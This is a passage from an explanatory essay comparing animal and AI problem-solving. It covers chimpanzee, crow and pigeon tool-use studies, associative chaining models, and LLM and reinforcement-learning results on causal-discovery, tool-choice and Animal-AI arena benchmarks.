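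Newer models are much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models four objects, two of which worked the machine. This table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule when they chose their own tests:

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
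| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under the "all" rule, and its successful trials took slightly fewer tests (10.4 compared with 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it fell short of the top human performers, a group they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 trials consist of only six arrangements, each repeated four times, which makes them less informative than their number suggests. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

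The same study measured how much people gain from acting. Another 102 adults each watched the tests of one active participant, so each pair saw the same evidence. Under the "all" rule, 45 per cent of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who acted. Choosing the tests helped, probably because people choose tests that answer their own questions.

A third group proposed tests but received the results of someone else's tests, and only 12 per cent of them found the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the person sees its result. These participants may also have mistaken each result for the answer to their own test, in which case the experiment misled them.

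### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl argues that statistical learning systems are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations" because they only find patterns in data. A thousand years of barometer readings and weather reports would not by themselves show whether pushing the needle changes the weather. A language model that learns only by predicting text may seem to have the same limit.

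In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner can learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments, and then use that method to discover causes that the records never mention. They trained a program to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, some of which influenced others. The links between the variables changed from round to round. In each round, the expert first changed every variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had learned to make one variable as large as possible.

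In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the program on systems in which D strongly influenced E, and asked it to make E as large as possible. It copied the expert's method, discovered the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best possible ones more closely than they matched those of simpler rules, such as choosing the variable most strongly correlated with E. When the program could only observe the new system, it could not succeed reliably.

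They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model saw four worked examples involving only two of these properties. It could then run its own tests and discover that the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Pearl's point about pure observation still stands, because the training records contained interventions and the program could also intervene during the test. But these results weaken the inference that a system which learned passively has seen only correlations. Human writing is full of reports of people changing things and seeing what happened, and a system that only reads those reports still gets the results of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues add that their systems were small and had no feedback loops,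 and that they expect learners with practice of their own to do better. GPT-5's results show that a system which has learned largely from text can choose its own tests and use them well, although it was reasonable in 2023 to suggest that LaMDA failed because blickets require self-directed exploration.

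## Tools used correctly at the first attempt

An animal that uses an unfamiliar object correctly at the first attempt has run no visible tests, whereas GPT-5 needed about ten to work out how a blicket detector worked. Köhler treated such first-attempt success in animals as a sign of insight. It would be good evidence of one-shot inference if the animal had not already learned the answer elsewhere.

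### Sultan, Koko and the box

In January 1914, Köhler put six young chimpanzees in a room and nailed a banana to the roof, out of reach. A wooden box stood about two and a half metres away. As he reports in *The Mentality of Apes*, all six jumped for the banana and missed. One of them, Sultan, gave up jumping and paced about. He then stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed on, jumped again and got the fruit. About five minutes had passed since Köhler put up the banana, but only a few seconds since Sultan had stopped at the box. The other five took no part. The next day Köhler put the box five metres away, and Sultan dragged it almost directly under the fruit.

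Another young chimpanzee, Koko, had a box to play with for a short time before his first test. About an hour later, Köhler hung fruit on a wall with the box a few metres away. Koko gave the box some gentle pushes while looking at the fruit. When Köhler added a piece of orange, Koko dragged the box three metres, climbed up and took the food, a little under 15 minutes after the start. But when Köhler moved the fruit along the wall a few minutes later, Koko dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short and flew into a rage. He failed four more tests over the next ten days and spent part of that time attacking the box. Nineteen days after his first success he solved the problem again, and he remembered the solution from then on.

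Thorndike's cats 1 and 6 also failed after several escapes, which is some of the better evidence that they did not understand the latch. By the same standard, Koko's first success doesn't show that he understood what the box was for. Köhler thought Koko had kept a vague sense that the box mattered. This is plausible, but an association would also give him that sense.

Köhler found that the chimpanzees also usually failed to use a tool they could not see together with the food, until they had practised a good deal. Tschego, an adult, had often used sticks to reach food outside her cage, but when the sticks lay behind her, she stepped on them and looked straight at them without using them. Sultan, however, once stopped tearing at a door bolt, ran round the corner of a corridor and came back with a box he had seen earlier, though only after Köhler had led him past it without success.

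Sultan's best-known achievement was joining two hollow sticks to make one long enough to reach a banana. He failed for more than an hour, at one point pushing one stick out with the other until it touched the fruit, which did not help. Köhler put a finger in the open end of one stick as a hint, but Sultan ignored it, and Köhler gave up and left him with the sticks. According to the keeper who stayed behind, within five minutes Sultan happened to hold the sticks in a straight line while playing, pushed one into the other and ran to the bars to use them. If the keeper was right, Sultan made the tool by accident but saw at once what to do with it.

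A later incident is more impressive than the discovery. Köhler threw Sultan two tubes without noticing that the wider one was closed at both ends. Sultan raised the thin tube to push it in, stopped, turned the wide one round to look at its other end, and dropped both without touching one to the other. An animal repeating a routine would have tried to join them. Sultan had joined many tubes by then and could have learned that only a tube with a visible hole works, but the incident resembles a transfer test, and he passed it.

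Stacking boxes gave the chimpanzees more trouble. They thought of adding a second box fairly quickly but found it much harder to place it so that it stayed up. Grande, the best builder, managed towers of four boxes after many collapses. The chimpanzees seem to have known that height would help without knowing much about what keeps a tower standing.

### Betty's hook

In 2002, a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Her mate had just flown off with the suitable tool, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of the same problem in cockatoos. Children up to the age of five failed the same task, and most did not succeed until they were eight.

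Betty may have bent tools before she bent the wire, although her feat became a textbook example of animal intelligence because bending seemed to be new to her. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and that ten of the birds bent the shaft. Most held the stick under a foot and pulled with the beak, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire. Betty had also lived in the wild until people caught her as a young bird.

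The plant stems are springy, so a crow has to flex them well past the shape it wants. The same force leaves a pronounced bend in soft wire. Betty could therefore have made her hook by treating the wire like a twig, without knowing that she needed a hook for the bucket.

Rutz and colleagues suggest a control that the original experiment lacked, a task where straight wire works just as well. If Betty had bent the wire anyway, the bending would not be evidence of what she understood. They also point out that their findings do not rule out causal understanding. In later trials with aluminium strips, Betty bent straight strips and partly straightened U-shaped ones. A fixed habit of bending would not explain the straightening, but practice might, since she developed her techniques over many trials.

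It is also unclear how much a young wild crow has to learn. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes inexperienced captive crows that, without a model to copy, made some of the same tools as wild crows. But *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* (2025) reports that captive adults skilled with sticks did not make the stepped tools that some wild crows cut from pandanus leaves. Betty could have used both inherited and learned habits when she worked with the wire.

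Researchers can avoid this problem by testing species that don't make hooks. Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a more convincing case than Betty, because rooks have also bent wire but do not use foraging tools in the wild. But nobody has ruled out that rooks bend twigs when they build nests. Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, took the same approach with five captive orangutans. Orangutans habitually use tools but are not known to make hooks habitually.

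### A cow with a broom

Veronika, a pet cow in Austria, became famous in January 2026 for scratching herself with a deck brush. Biologists Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg watched her use it over 70 trials, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*. She lifted the brush with her tongue and gripped it with her teeth. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that she scrubbed the thick skin on her upper body hard with the bristles and pushed the smooth end gently against her more delicate underside.

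Veronika's use of the brush easily meets the standard definition of tool use, since she holds it and turns it to suit the job. Using two ends of one object for different purposes is also rare, and researchers had consistently seen it only in people and chimpanzees. But this was not her first attempt, because she was 13 when the study came out and had started using fallen branches years earlier. Her owner then gave her sticks and rakes to practise with.

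Scratching an itch also provides immediate feedback. A cow that scrapes her udder with stiff bristles will quickly find that she prefers the handle, and the law of effect can explain why she keeps using it there. A new brush with soft bristles and a rough handle would be a useful test. If Veronika chose the soft bristles for her udder the first time she used it, after only looking at it or feeling it with her tongue, she would be doing more than following the rule "handle below, bristles above".

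Goffin's cockatoos, the parrots that opened the five-lock box, may offer better evidence of invention. Reindl, Tennie and colleagues (2022), in *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*, list them with chimpanzees and capuchins as species that have, in captivity, worked out how to use a set of different tools for one job without copying anyone. The cockatoos may still have needed many attempts.

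### Pigeons with a cardboard box

Pigeons do not normally push boxes around or climb on them to reach things, so an experimenter can control nearly everything they know about boxes. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) used pigeons to test how much the success of Köhler's chimpanzees might have depended on earlier experience.

They taught pigeons two separate skills. In one, the birds earned grain by pushing a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which appeared in different places at the base of the wall. In the other, the box stayed fixed under a toy banana, and they earned grain by climbing onto the box and pecking the banana. The birds also spent time alone with the banana out of reach until they stopped jumping and flying at it. They never earned anything for pushing the box while the banana was present.

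For the test, Epstein and colleagues hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The first three birds looked back and forth between the two and seemed confused. Then each bird fairly suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course, and stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, note that all three solved the problem in less than two minutes.

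Other birds received only part of the training:

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 | All solved it, one after 24 minutes |
| Full training, but still jumped at the banana | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Pecked the banana but never learned to climb | 2 | Neither reached the banana, even with the box beneath it |
| Climbed and pecked but never learned to push | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
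| Climbed and pecked, and pushed without a target | 2 | Both pushed aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |

(The slow bird in the first row had bright filming lights above it. It solved the problem within four minutes of someone turning them down.)

The groups are tiny, but it is fairly clear that a sudden solution that looks like insight depended on what the birds had learned beforehand. Nobody had recorded what Sultan had learned beforehand. Epstein (1987) reports in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* that another pigeon combined four separately trained acts: opening a door to get at a box, pushing the box under the banana, climbing and pecking.

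Epstein and colleagues explain the end of the solution better than the beginning. In their account, once a bird has pushed the box under the banana, the familiar scene prompts it to climb and peck. They say it is unclear why the birds first pushed towards the banana. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot did not push it to the banana until they had also learned to peck the banana. Apparently, the banana had to matter to them before it could replace the spot as a target.

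The experiment doesn't rule out insight in the pigeons. A bird might have used its training to understand the problem. A person also needs to know what boxes are before thinking of standing on one. Cook and Fowler therefore repeated the experiment and added a test of whether pigeons know what the box is for.

Cook and Fowler's first bird pushed the box around for 20 minutes without climbing on it, although the box was often near the banana. It had learned to push until grain arrived, so it had no reason to stop. Cook and Fowler then added training periods with no target spot, during which pushing earned nothing. They also made the bird wait two seconds for its reward after it pushed the box onto the spot. After six of these sessions, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. A second bird, trained this way before its first test, took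 166 seconds. Someone who saw only the successful tests would have had no reason to suspect that they depended on these details of the training.

In the new test, the pigeons could choose between two blue boxes. One had a flat top, while the other had a funnel and metal knobs sticking up so that a bird couldn't stand on it. The pigeons had earned equal rewards for moving each. A bird that knew why it needed a box should have moved the flat one.

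One pigeon pushed both boxes and never solved the problem. Over two tests it moved the flat box 443 centimetres and the useless one 375. Another pigeon reached the banana in all three of its tests, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the flat one 183. When it had only the flat box, it reached the banana in 24 seconds. It also learned within one session to earn grain by moving only the useless box, so it could tell the two apart.

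Sultan's closed tube was a similar test, and he did what the pigeons did not. But the pigeons had never stood on either blue box, only on others, so they had to judge a new surface by sight. Nearly all the evidence comes from two birds, so the result is better evidence about Epstein's training than about the limits of pigeons.

### Chaining, step by step

Picking up a stick, like opening the first lock on a lockbox, brings no food by itself. Chaining explains how an animal could still learn to do it. If holding a stick regularly leads to food, holding one becomes rewarding in itself, and the animal will then learn to do whatever gets it a stick. Dog trainers use the same principle when they follow a click with a biscuit until the dog will work for the click.

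Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, express this in two equations. Suppose an animal in one situation does something that leads to a new situation:

change in the value of the act = α × (food + value of the new situation − current value of the act)

change in the value of the old situation = α × (food + value of the new situation − current value of the old situation)

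Here "food" is whatever the animal eats in the new situation, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The rate can differ between the two equations, but the example below uses 0.5 for both.

Suppose an ape can see a banana worth 10 units outside its cage and has a stick on the floor. It has to pick up the stick and then rake in the banana, and all values start at zero. On the first success, picking up the stick does not gain value, because holding the stick is still worth nothing. Raking then brings in the banana, so the value of holding the stick rises by 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second success, holding the stick is already worth 5, so the value of picking it up rises by 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5.

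The model also turns values into choices. The probability of an act is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value, where β sets how strongly the animal favours valuable acts. If β is 0.5 and the ape has nine other acts worth nothing, the example develops like this:

| Successes so far | Value of holding the stick | Value of picking it up | Chance of picking it up next |
|---|---|---|---|
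| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 58% |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.88 | 78% |
| 5 | 9.69 | 8.13 | 87% |

Without chaining, the last column would stay at 10 per cent for ever.

Now suppose that the ape has already practised raking with sticks that a keeper put in its hand, so holding a stick has a value of nearly 10. The first time the ape happens to pick up a stick from the floor, the value of picking one up rises from 0 to about 5, and the chance that it will do so again rises from 10 to almost 58 per cent, all before it has touched the banana. A visitor who missed the practice would see an ape grab a stick, use it expertly and soon do it again.

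Chaining is slow if the animal has to discover every step by itself. If each step offers ten possible acts and any mistake sends the animal back to the beginning, a two-step task takes about 10² = 100 attempts to learn and a four-step task about 10,000. The animal needs far fewer attempts if it sometimes starts near the end, like a squirrel that finds a nut with a cracked shell. A trainer who teaches the steps in reverse order, starting with the last, can reduce the four-step task to about 40 attempts.

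Enquist and colleagues conclude that associative learning, with some help from inherited tendencies, may be enough to explain how most or all non-human animals come to behave efficiently, including when they use tools. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) used an associative learning model to simulate two studies in which apes and ravens seemed to plan ahead, for example by saving tools for later. Lind finds it odd that researchers dismiss associative learning in animals as too weak to produce flexible behaviour when artificial intelligence built on it can beat people at chess.

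This seriously challenges any claim that rests only on an animal having solved a problem of several steps. But chaining explains how an act becomes more likely after it has worked, and something else has to produce the act the first time, such as luck, an inherited tendency, or a resemblance to something the animal already knows. Epstein's pigeons pushed the box toward the banana on their first test, rather than pushing it at random. A resemblance between the banana and the green spot would explain this, but Epstein and colleagues call that part of the account unclear.

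Enquist and colleagues let genes set the learning rates and starting preferences for each species and situation. This is realistic, since a squirrel with a nut tries biting and prying rather than unrelated actions, but it also means that someone can fit the model to almost any result after seeing it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring inherited tendencies separately instead of assuming them, as Rutz and colleagues did with stick bending in crows.

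Reindl and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75 per cent of three-year-olds could rake in a toy, and more than 75 per cent could push a toy out of a tube with a stick. When the children had to rake in the stick and then use it in the tube, only 25 to 37 per cent succeeded. If the two steps were independent, at least 56 per cent should have managed both. Chaining could explain the shortfall, because one or two successes with a stick give it little value compared with the weeks of training that Epstein's pigeons received. But these failures don't show that three-year-olds know nothing about sticks, and failing a two-step task doesn't show that about an ape or a crow either.

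### Simulate, try, update

People usually imagine a few options, try the best one and adjust, an approach between blind trial and error and a perfect first attempt. To study this, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum built a computer game called Virtual Tools, described in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019). The player sees a two-dimensional scene with ramps, blocks and balls, and has to get a red object into a green area. To do this, the player chooses one of three oddly shaped tools and places it somewhere in the scene. Gravity and collisions then determine how the objects move. If the attempt fails, the player can reset the scene and try again.

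Ninety-four people each played 14 of the 20 levels. On average, they solved 81 per cent and needed about 4.5 attempts per level. Only 31 per cent solved the hardest level. Adults therefore usually fail at the first attempt even though they understand that balls roll downhill, so an animal's failure at the first attempt doesn't show that it lacks causal understanding.

Twelve of the levels formed six pairs that looked almost the same but differed in a small detail of the goal or objects. In four of the pairs, people placed their first tool differently in the two versions, before they had seen anything move. Comparing first placements is a transfer test that can detect understanding even in a player whose first attempt misses.

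Allen and colleagues then wrote a program to play the game in the same way:

1. It proposes a tool and a position above or below one of the movable objects.
2. It runs the proposal four times in a physics simulator that adds random errors to collisions, and scores the average result.
3. If the score is high enough, it tries the placement for real. After considering five proposals without finding a good one, it tries the best so far.
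4. It shifts its later proposals towards placements that scored well, in the simulator or in the real game.

Near misses earn partial credit. For example, if the red ball would get no closer than 10 centimetres to the goal without a tool, and the four simulated attempts bring it within 4, 2, 3 and 3 centimetres, the average distance is 3 centimetres and the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The program needed 4.2 attempts per level, against 4.5 for people, and its success rate was similar to theirs. Levels that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the program (the correlation between their success rates was 0.86). Removing the simulator, the sensible first proposals or the updating made the program perform worse. On ten new levels, tested with 50 other people, the program's results were again close to people's.

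For comparison, Allen and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program that learns which placements succeed but cannot predict what a placement will do. It practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels, far more than any person in the study, and could still adjust its choices during the test. Even so, it solved levels at a rate barely above random placement and used more attempts than any of the serious alternatives. The curiosity-driven programs in the grid-world trap tube had a similar problem with new layouts. Both results are from 2019 and involve fairly simple learners, so they do not show that a larger system would also need a simulator.

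The simulator also gives the program its advantage over an animal. The programmers supplied the laws of motion, whereas a chimpanzee has to acquire whatever it knows about boxes. The game therefore shows what knowledge of a mechanism is useful for, but not how a learner could acquire that knowledge.

The program usually fails on two extra levels. In one, a tool fits exactly into a hole in the scene. Many people quickly notice this, but the program solves the level only 10 per cent of the time because it has to find the right placement by chance. In the other, the player has to launch a ball over a barrier with an unreliable catapult. The program succeeds only 8 per cent of the time because it keeps knocking a different ball towards the goal, which earns a good score for closeness. Sultan got stuck in a similar way for much of his hour with the two sticks, pushing one with the other until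 it touched the banana. AVJ-WM, the video program that predicted well but planned badly, also suffered from poor scoring of its predicted results.

### A racket for a spade

A language model can take a simpler tool test, in which it only says which object it would use. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) presents 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing, such as hammering in a nail without a hammer. The options include two objects that people associate with the missing tool but that would not work, one irrelevant object, and one object unrelated to the tool that would work. In the nail problem, a saucepan would work because it is heavy, hard and flat, while a screwdriver is only associated with hammers.

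A model that follows associations between words will pick the screwdriver in these problems, much as an animal that follows the proximity rule pulls the wrong string when the strings are crossed. Gjerde and colleagues wrote the problems from scratch so that the models could not have seen the answers.

One hundred British adults chose the correct object 85.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it had to answer immediately, but it scored 85 per cent when the prompt told it to assess each object separately first. The older GPT-3.5 did far worse. Both people and models made more mistakes when there were five extra objects. With pictures of the objects instead of words, people and GPT-4o did about as well as before, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse.

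The prompt with which GPT-4o matched people included advice on how to approach the problem. The human participants got no such advice, although 23 per cent said they had reasoned about the objects' properties and 65 per cent said they had pictured the scene. Still, simple association can't easily explain the result, because the wrong options were designed to exploit it. In an earlier study by Yiu and colleagues, with three options per problem, GPT-4 scored 75.9 per cent, children 85.2 per cent and adults 95.7 per cent. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of invention. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between children and adults was larger than that between GPT-4 and children.

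A model that chooses from a list does not have to notice that an object could be a tool. Tschego looked straight at her sticks and did not see a use for them, but a problem in Gjerde's format would have listed the sticks as an option. *PhysToolBench* (2025) goes further by testing whether models that accept images can recognise tools, understand how they work and make a substitute from surrounding objects when no ordinary tool is available. The researchers found a significant weakness in understanding tools across 32 models.

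A newer test with almost the same name, PhysTool-Bench, gives models a scene and an instruction. The models must list every tool they can see, then choose the ones the job requires and put them in order of use. *Beyond APIs* (2026) reports results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models had difficulty recognising the tools, but their main difficulty was matching tools to the job, which they often failed to do even when they had perceived the scene correctly.

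## Animal tests inside a virtual arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a free research game set in a three-dimensional arena, where the player has to find a useful object, move it and then fetch the food. By contrast, a language model that picks a saucepan from a list to hammer in a nail doesn't have to move the saucepan. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe the environment as a virtual laboratory in *The Animal-AI Environment*. Programs and people can already take the same tests there, and its designers kept the controls simple enough for primates to use.

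The arena is a fenced square 40 units across. The player is a ball one unit wide that sees the arena from its own position. It can move forwards or backwards and turn in steps of six degrees. It has no hands, so it can only move things by bumping into them. Food is green and yellow balls, which the player eats by touching them. Touching a red zone ends the attempt. Researchers add walls, transparent barriers, ramps, tunnels and blocks, and software called a physics engine calculates how objects fall, slide and collide. The player usually loses points as time passes, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger did for Thorndike's cats.

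The game has 900 tasks, which are 300 tests in three slightly different versions each. Most copy animal experiments. The tasks form ten levels, from fetching food in an open arena to problems that require a tool.

### Pulling a string without hands

One of the tool tasks is a version of string pulling. The food lies inside a red zone, and only a U-shaped block can get it out. To succeed, the player has to do the following:

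1. Find the food and stay out of the red zone.
2. Pick the U-shaped block, which can hook the food.
3. Go to the near end of the block and push it away from the red zone, either by facing away from the food or by backing into the block.
4. Keep pushing until the far end has dragged the food clear.
5. Turn round and touch the food.

The block works like a string, because moving the near end also moves the far end. The arena also has a trap-tube task with two blocks that the player can push. Pushing one of them knocks the food into a red zone, so a wrong push has consequences, unlike in the grid-world trap tube.

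### The 2019 contest

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 60 teams spent four months training programs for these tasks. The teams could build any practice arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret and told each team only how many its program had passed. The secrecy served the same purpose as counting only an animal's first attempt at a new problem.

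Most teams used reinforcement learning. For comparison, the organisers wrote a very simple program that steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of harmful things. The table shows how many tests it passed in some of the 12 categories, alongside the entries that beat it overall:

| Type of task | Colour-following program | Average entry | Best score by any entry |
|---|---|---|---|
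| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Detours around a barrier | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Food that goes out of sight | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

A program can evidently pass most of the easy tasks by heading for the right colour. The trained programs were clearly better at detours, where the player has to move away from the food first. But the best tool-use score was only 12 out of 126 tests.

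The scores for support and gravity were low because many programs did not respond to food in the upper half of the picture, which the organisers discovered by watching them. The programs had practised mainly with food on the ground. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the programs did not understand gravity.

The winning program, Trrrrr, had a similar quirk. Its designer, Denys Makoviichuk, had given it a small reward for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps. This helped when the food was at the top, but in one later test the food had dropped into a hole, and Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for it.

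### Fifty-two children and thirty programs

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave 40 of the tasks to children aged six to ten, who played online at home. They compared 52 children with 30 programs from the contest. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent.

The children and the programs scored about the same on the first two levels, which involve fetching food and choosing between rewards. The children did better on all the others. The two best programs, Trrrrr and ironbar, both drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it, much as Osthaus's dogs pawed at the barrier in front of their food.

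Some changes that should not matter had a large effect on the programs. Their scores on a simple walk to the food were very different when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours. The researchers also claim that swapping the positions of the player and the food in a maze affected the programs, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared each version with an earlier maze and found a significant difference for one (p = 0.03) but not for the other (p = 0.054), and these p-values are almost the same. Trrrrr's scores are better evidence, because it did well on one version and very badly on the other.

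The two best programs, Ironbar and Trrrrr, had total scores within 0.2 per cent of each other but differed widely on individual tasks. Two tasks reward a player for waiting until better food rolls within reach. Ironbar passed only one of them, and Trrrrr passed only the other. The researchers suspect that neither program had a general ability to wait, and that each happened to suit one layout.

The comparison favoured the children in some ways. They had twice as long for each task, because adults in a pilot study could not finish in the time the programs had. They could also learn from one task to the next. Of the 107 children who provided some data, only 59 completed all 40 tasks, and those who gave up may have been the weaker players. The programs had advantages too. For example, they received their exact speed, which probably helped them when the lights went out. Among the children, experience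 with video games seemed to explain the scores better than age did.

### Why the children failed with the hook

Children and programs both did badly on the tool tasks, although at least six children solved each task. The average child did better than the two best programs on two tasks that involved pushing blocks to get food, but about as badly as those programs on the two string-pulling tasks.

This is unlikely to be because the children did not understand pulling, since human babies can pull in a real horizontal string at about 42 weeks. The researchers point out that the virtual hook was too large for a player to see all of it at once. There was also no pulling action, so the children had to turn their backs on the food or reverse into the block. They therefore did not get the usual perceptual feedback, and Taylor's crows had also struggled without it.

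If the controls can make a nine-year-old fail a task that a baby passes, the programs' failure on the same task is weak evidence of what they had learned about hooks. The detour results are better evidence of a real difference between the children and the programs, because the children managed those tasks with the same awkward controls.

### Dreamer-v3

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning program that uses a world model and had done very well in the video game Minecraft. They trained it on one version of each of the 300 tests and then tested it on all 900 tasks. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the contest, even though it had practised on a third of the tasks and the contest programs had seen none of them.

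Voudouris and colleagues summarise the results as odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. They report that children were 47 times more likely to pass than a program moving at random, but the figure of 47 applies to the odds. A random program passes a first-level task about 5 per cent of the time according to their statistical model, so its chance could not possibly be 47 times higher. Converting the odds back gives more sensible figures:

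| Player | Odds of passing, relative to random moves | Implied chance of passing a first-level task |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1 | 5% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.6 | 3% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 | 24% |
| Ironbar and Trrrrr | 22 | Just over 50% |
| Children | 47 | 70% |

Even these figures are rough, because the model assumes that each player has the same advantage at every level, but ironbar and Trrrrr did better than the children at fetching food and much worse at most other tasks.

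The most surprising result is that the standard version of PPO would have come 61st, one place below random moves, even though ironbar and Trrrrr are both customised versions of it. More practice cannot fully explain the difference, since ironbar trained for 20 million steps and the standard version for 25 million. Ironbar's and Trrrrr's designers had made their own practice arenas, which probably mattered a great deal. A low score for one trained program is therefore poor evidence about what its learning method can achieve.

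The same researchers also built a virtual version of the box in which a rat presses a lever for food. The player must press a button and then collect the food that appears. Dreamer-v3 learned this within two million steps, and did better when it began training right in front of the button, where it was likely to hit the button by accident. A hand-written program often reached the button but could not press it reliably, because its sensors did not show which side to press. As with Thorndike's box Z, success shows only that the player has learned an association.

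### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, control the player. The models tried the same 40 tasks as the children, three times each. A written prompt explained the goal, the dangers and which objects would move. The model then received a picture and wrote a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps. The game carried out the script and returned one new picture.

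The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and succeeded only occasionally on the levels for spatial reasoning, unusual colours and hidden objects. They scored close to zero on the tool tasks. The children did better than the models on every level, and no model did better than the contest's ten best programs. Those programs also did very badly on the hardest levels, so the scores there can't show whether they or the models were worse.

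Each model had only 12 trials per level, so a model that passes one trial in ten on average would still fail all 12 more than a quarter of the time. The researchers also added a worked example with pictures, to match the short video that the children had watched. This made little difference overall on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two, while Gemini got worse on two.

These scores come from 2024 models that their makers have since replaced, so they are not a guide to what current models can do. A more recent test, *CheeseBench* (2026), takes its tasks from published experiments with rodents. The language models get no task-specific instructions, and their only feedback is a numerical reward. This puts them closer to the position of an animal, which can't be told about the task beforehand.

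### The case for animal common sense

The arena reflects the view that AI researchers should try to build a grasp of objects, space and causes before language. Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*. They note that most tests of common sense use language, which they think is the wrong place to start. Understanding the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle" requires knowing what an object is, what it means to fall, and how the fall relates to the smashing. Many animals have some grasp of objects, space and causes without any language, and Shanahan and colleagues conclude that human language rests on these abilities.

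They also explain why tests for animals had rarely suited computers before. An experimenter can assume that a rat has a body, perceives objects and wants food. None of this is true of a voice assistant. A reinforcement learning program in a virtual arena at least has a position, can move things and pursues a reward.

But the program may not treat objects as objects. It can succeed by learning which patterns of pixels come before a reward. Shanahan and colleagues would look at what a program does with an unfamiliar object. An animal that approaches such an object, looks behind it and pushes it already seems to expect that it has a back and can move. The researchers propose transfer tests like those Seed gave her rooks.

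Shanahan and colleagues give a convincing reason to test these abilities directly, but their claim about the order of learning is more doubtful. In 2020 they thought that systems trained only on text might never match human common sense because they lack experience in the world. Language models have since become good at choosing unusual tools and at finding hidden causes by running their own tests, without first learning to move around an arena. This could mean that language carries more information about objects than Shanahan and colleagues expected. Yet the 2024 models could discuss physics fluently and still fail to get a green ball, so being able to talk about physics clearly does not guarantee being able to act on it.

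### Making the comparison fair

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, warn against both overestimating and underestimating abilities. Researchers once thought that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs failed when an experimenter moved the food in a container. They later found that the container had distracted the dogs. Language models can likewise fail at adding large numbers because of how their software splits the digits into chunks, and splitting them differently greatly improves the results.

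Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is the standard example of the opposite mistake. He seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when he could not see the questioner's face. The horse stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

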